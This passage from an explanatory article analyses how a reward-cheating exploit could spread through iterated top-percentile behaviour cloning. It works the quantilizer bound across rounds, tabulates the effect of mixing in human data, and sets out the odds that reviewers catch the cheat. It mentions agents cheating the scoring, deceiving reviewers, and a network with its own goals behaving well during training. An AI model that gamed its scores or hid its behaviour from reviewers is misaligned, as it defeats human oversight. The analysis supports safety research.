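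Amin and colleagues also trained the model on the same data with PPO and with a method that gives more weight to actions with high advantages. Both produced much lower throughput. This is weaker evidence against PPO than it looks, because PPO normally learns from attempts by its current policy, and here it had to learn from attempts by other policies.

### How fast an unwanted behaviour can spread

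The safety case for this kind of loop is partly that the agent starts by learning from people. This lets it avoid the most dangerous early trial and error and pick up habits that the score doesn't measure, such as not knocking over vases. Practice can erode these habits, but the main claim is that new behaviour would spread slowly enough for people to notice it and give it a bad score.

Suppose a program stores 10,000 episodes and trains the agent to act like the top 5%. In one of those 500 top episodes, the agent happened to find a way to cheat the scoring. The next policy should then cheat about 0.2% of the time.

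A capable network conditioned on a percentile of return will probably not switch to cheating as soon as it learns from one episode that far higher scores are possible. Training rewards it for predicting all 500 episodes, and a network that always cheated would predict 499 of them badly. But if the condition is the highest return on record, and only the cheating episode earned that return, exact conditioning leads to cheating every time. A fixed, very high target carries a similar risk, and such targets worked better than percentiles for Zheng and colleagues. Developers may therefore have to choose between caution and performance.

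Even with a percentile, the spread is slow only at first. One round of keeping the top 5% can make an outcome up to 20 times as likely, by the 1/q bound for quantilizers. The next round applies the same factor to the new policy, so after three rounds the limit is

20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000

times the probability in the original data. If cheating always scores in the top 5%, it rises from 0.01% of episodes to 0.2%, then 4%, then 80%. Three rounds of keeping the top 5% amount to one round of keeping the top 0.0125%, with a correspondingly weak guarantee.

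With a fixed pass mark for text, every answer passes after one exact round, so further rounds change nothing. A percentile target avoids this because some episodes are always in the top 5%.

The limit of 8,000 is also optimistic, because luck in a task with many steps can break it within a single round. The loop also relies on randomness and network errors to discover new behaviour. Some of that behaviour had zero probability in the original data, so a limit defined as a multiple of its original rate cannot hold.

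People have a good chance to intervene if they review the highest-scoring episodes. After one round, about 20 of 10,000 new episodes contain the cheat. A reviewer who checks 100 episodes at random has an 18% chance of seeing one, while a reviewer who checks 100 of the 500 highest-scoring episodes has a 99% chance. This works only if reviewers recognise the cheat, which is much harder if the agent has learned to deceive them.

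Supporters of the loop acknowledge other weaknesses. The network may act unpredictably in situations unlike its data. A harmful plan could appear suddenly if it differs from a good one in only a few actions. And a network that has developed its own goals might behave well throughout training because of those goals.

### Keeping some of the original data

One proposal for slowing the spread is to draw a fixed share of each round's training episodes, perhaps half, from the original human data. How well this works depends on whether the program adds the human episodes before or after it selects the top 5%. The table tracks a cheat that starts at 0.01% of episodes in both the human data and the agent's behaviour, and always scores in the top 5%.

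| Round | New episodes only | Half human, mixed before selection | Half human, mixed after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 80% | 21% | 21% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

If the program mixes the data before selecting from it, the cheating episodes eventually outscore the human ones and fill the selection. If it selects from each source separately, half of the examples always come from people, so the rate of cheating stays near 50%. In both cases, keeping half of the data human delays the cheating very little.

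To stop the cheating rate from growing, the human share has to exceed 95%. Each round multiplies the cheating rate in the agent's own episodes by up to 20, so those episodes must make up less than a twentieth of the examples. With a human share of 97.5%, the cheating rate settles at 0.39%, but the agent then learns almost entirely from the original data and gains little from practice. A fixed share of human data is therefore more useful as a supplement to reviewing high-scoring episodes than as a replacement for it.

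In existing systems, the original data's share of the training data shrinks over time. In the online decision transformer, new data gradually replace the original data, according to *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024). Amin and colleagues keep all the demonstrations for a task, but these become a smaller part of the total as practice continues. They also restart training from the original pre-trained model in each round, which they found useful for avoiding drift.

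The claim about slow spread would be easy to test. A researcher could train an agent on human play that doesn't use a known exploit, such as the bug in the Atari game Qbert that gives unlimited points. Once the agent first found the exploit, the researcher would count the rounds until the agent used it regularly, and compare that number with the number under KL-penalised training. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. Zheng and colleagues measured the agent's score but not how it earned its points.

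The closest available evidence is the T-shirt collar experiment, in which Amin and colleagues set out to change one specific habit of a robot. After two rounds totaling 1,200 attempts, the robot got the collar right 97% of the time. It had sometimes folded the shirt correctly before, so this was an easier change than the spread of a one-in-10,000 cheat. Still, if an unwanted habit spread as fast, people would have only one or two rounds to catch it.
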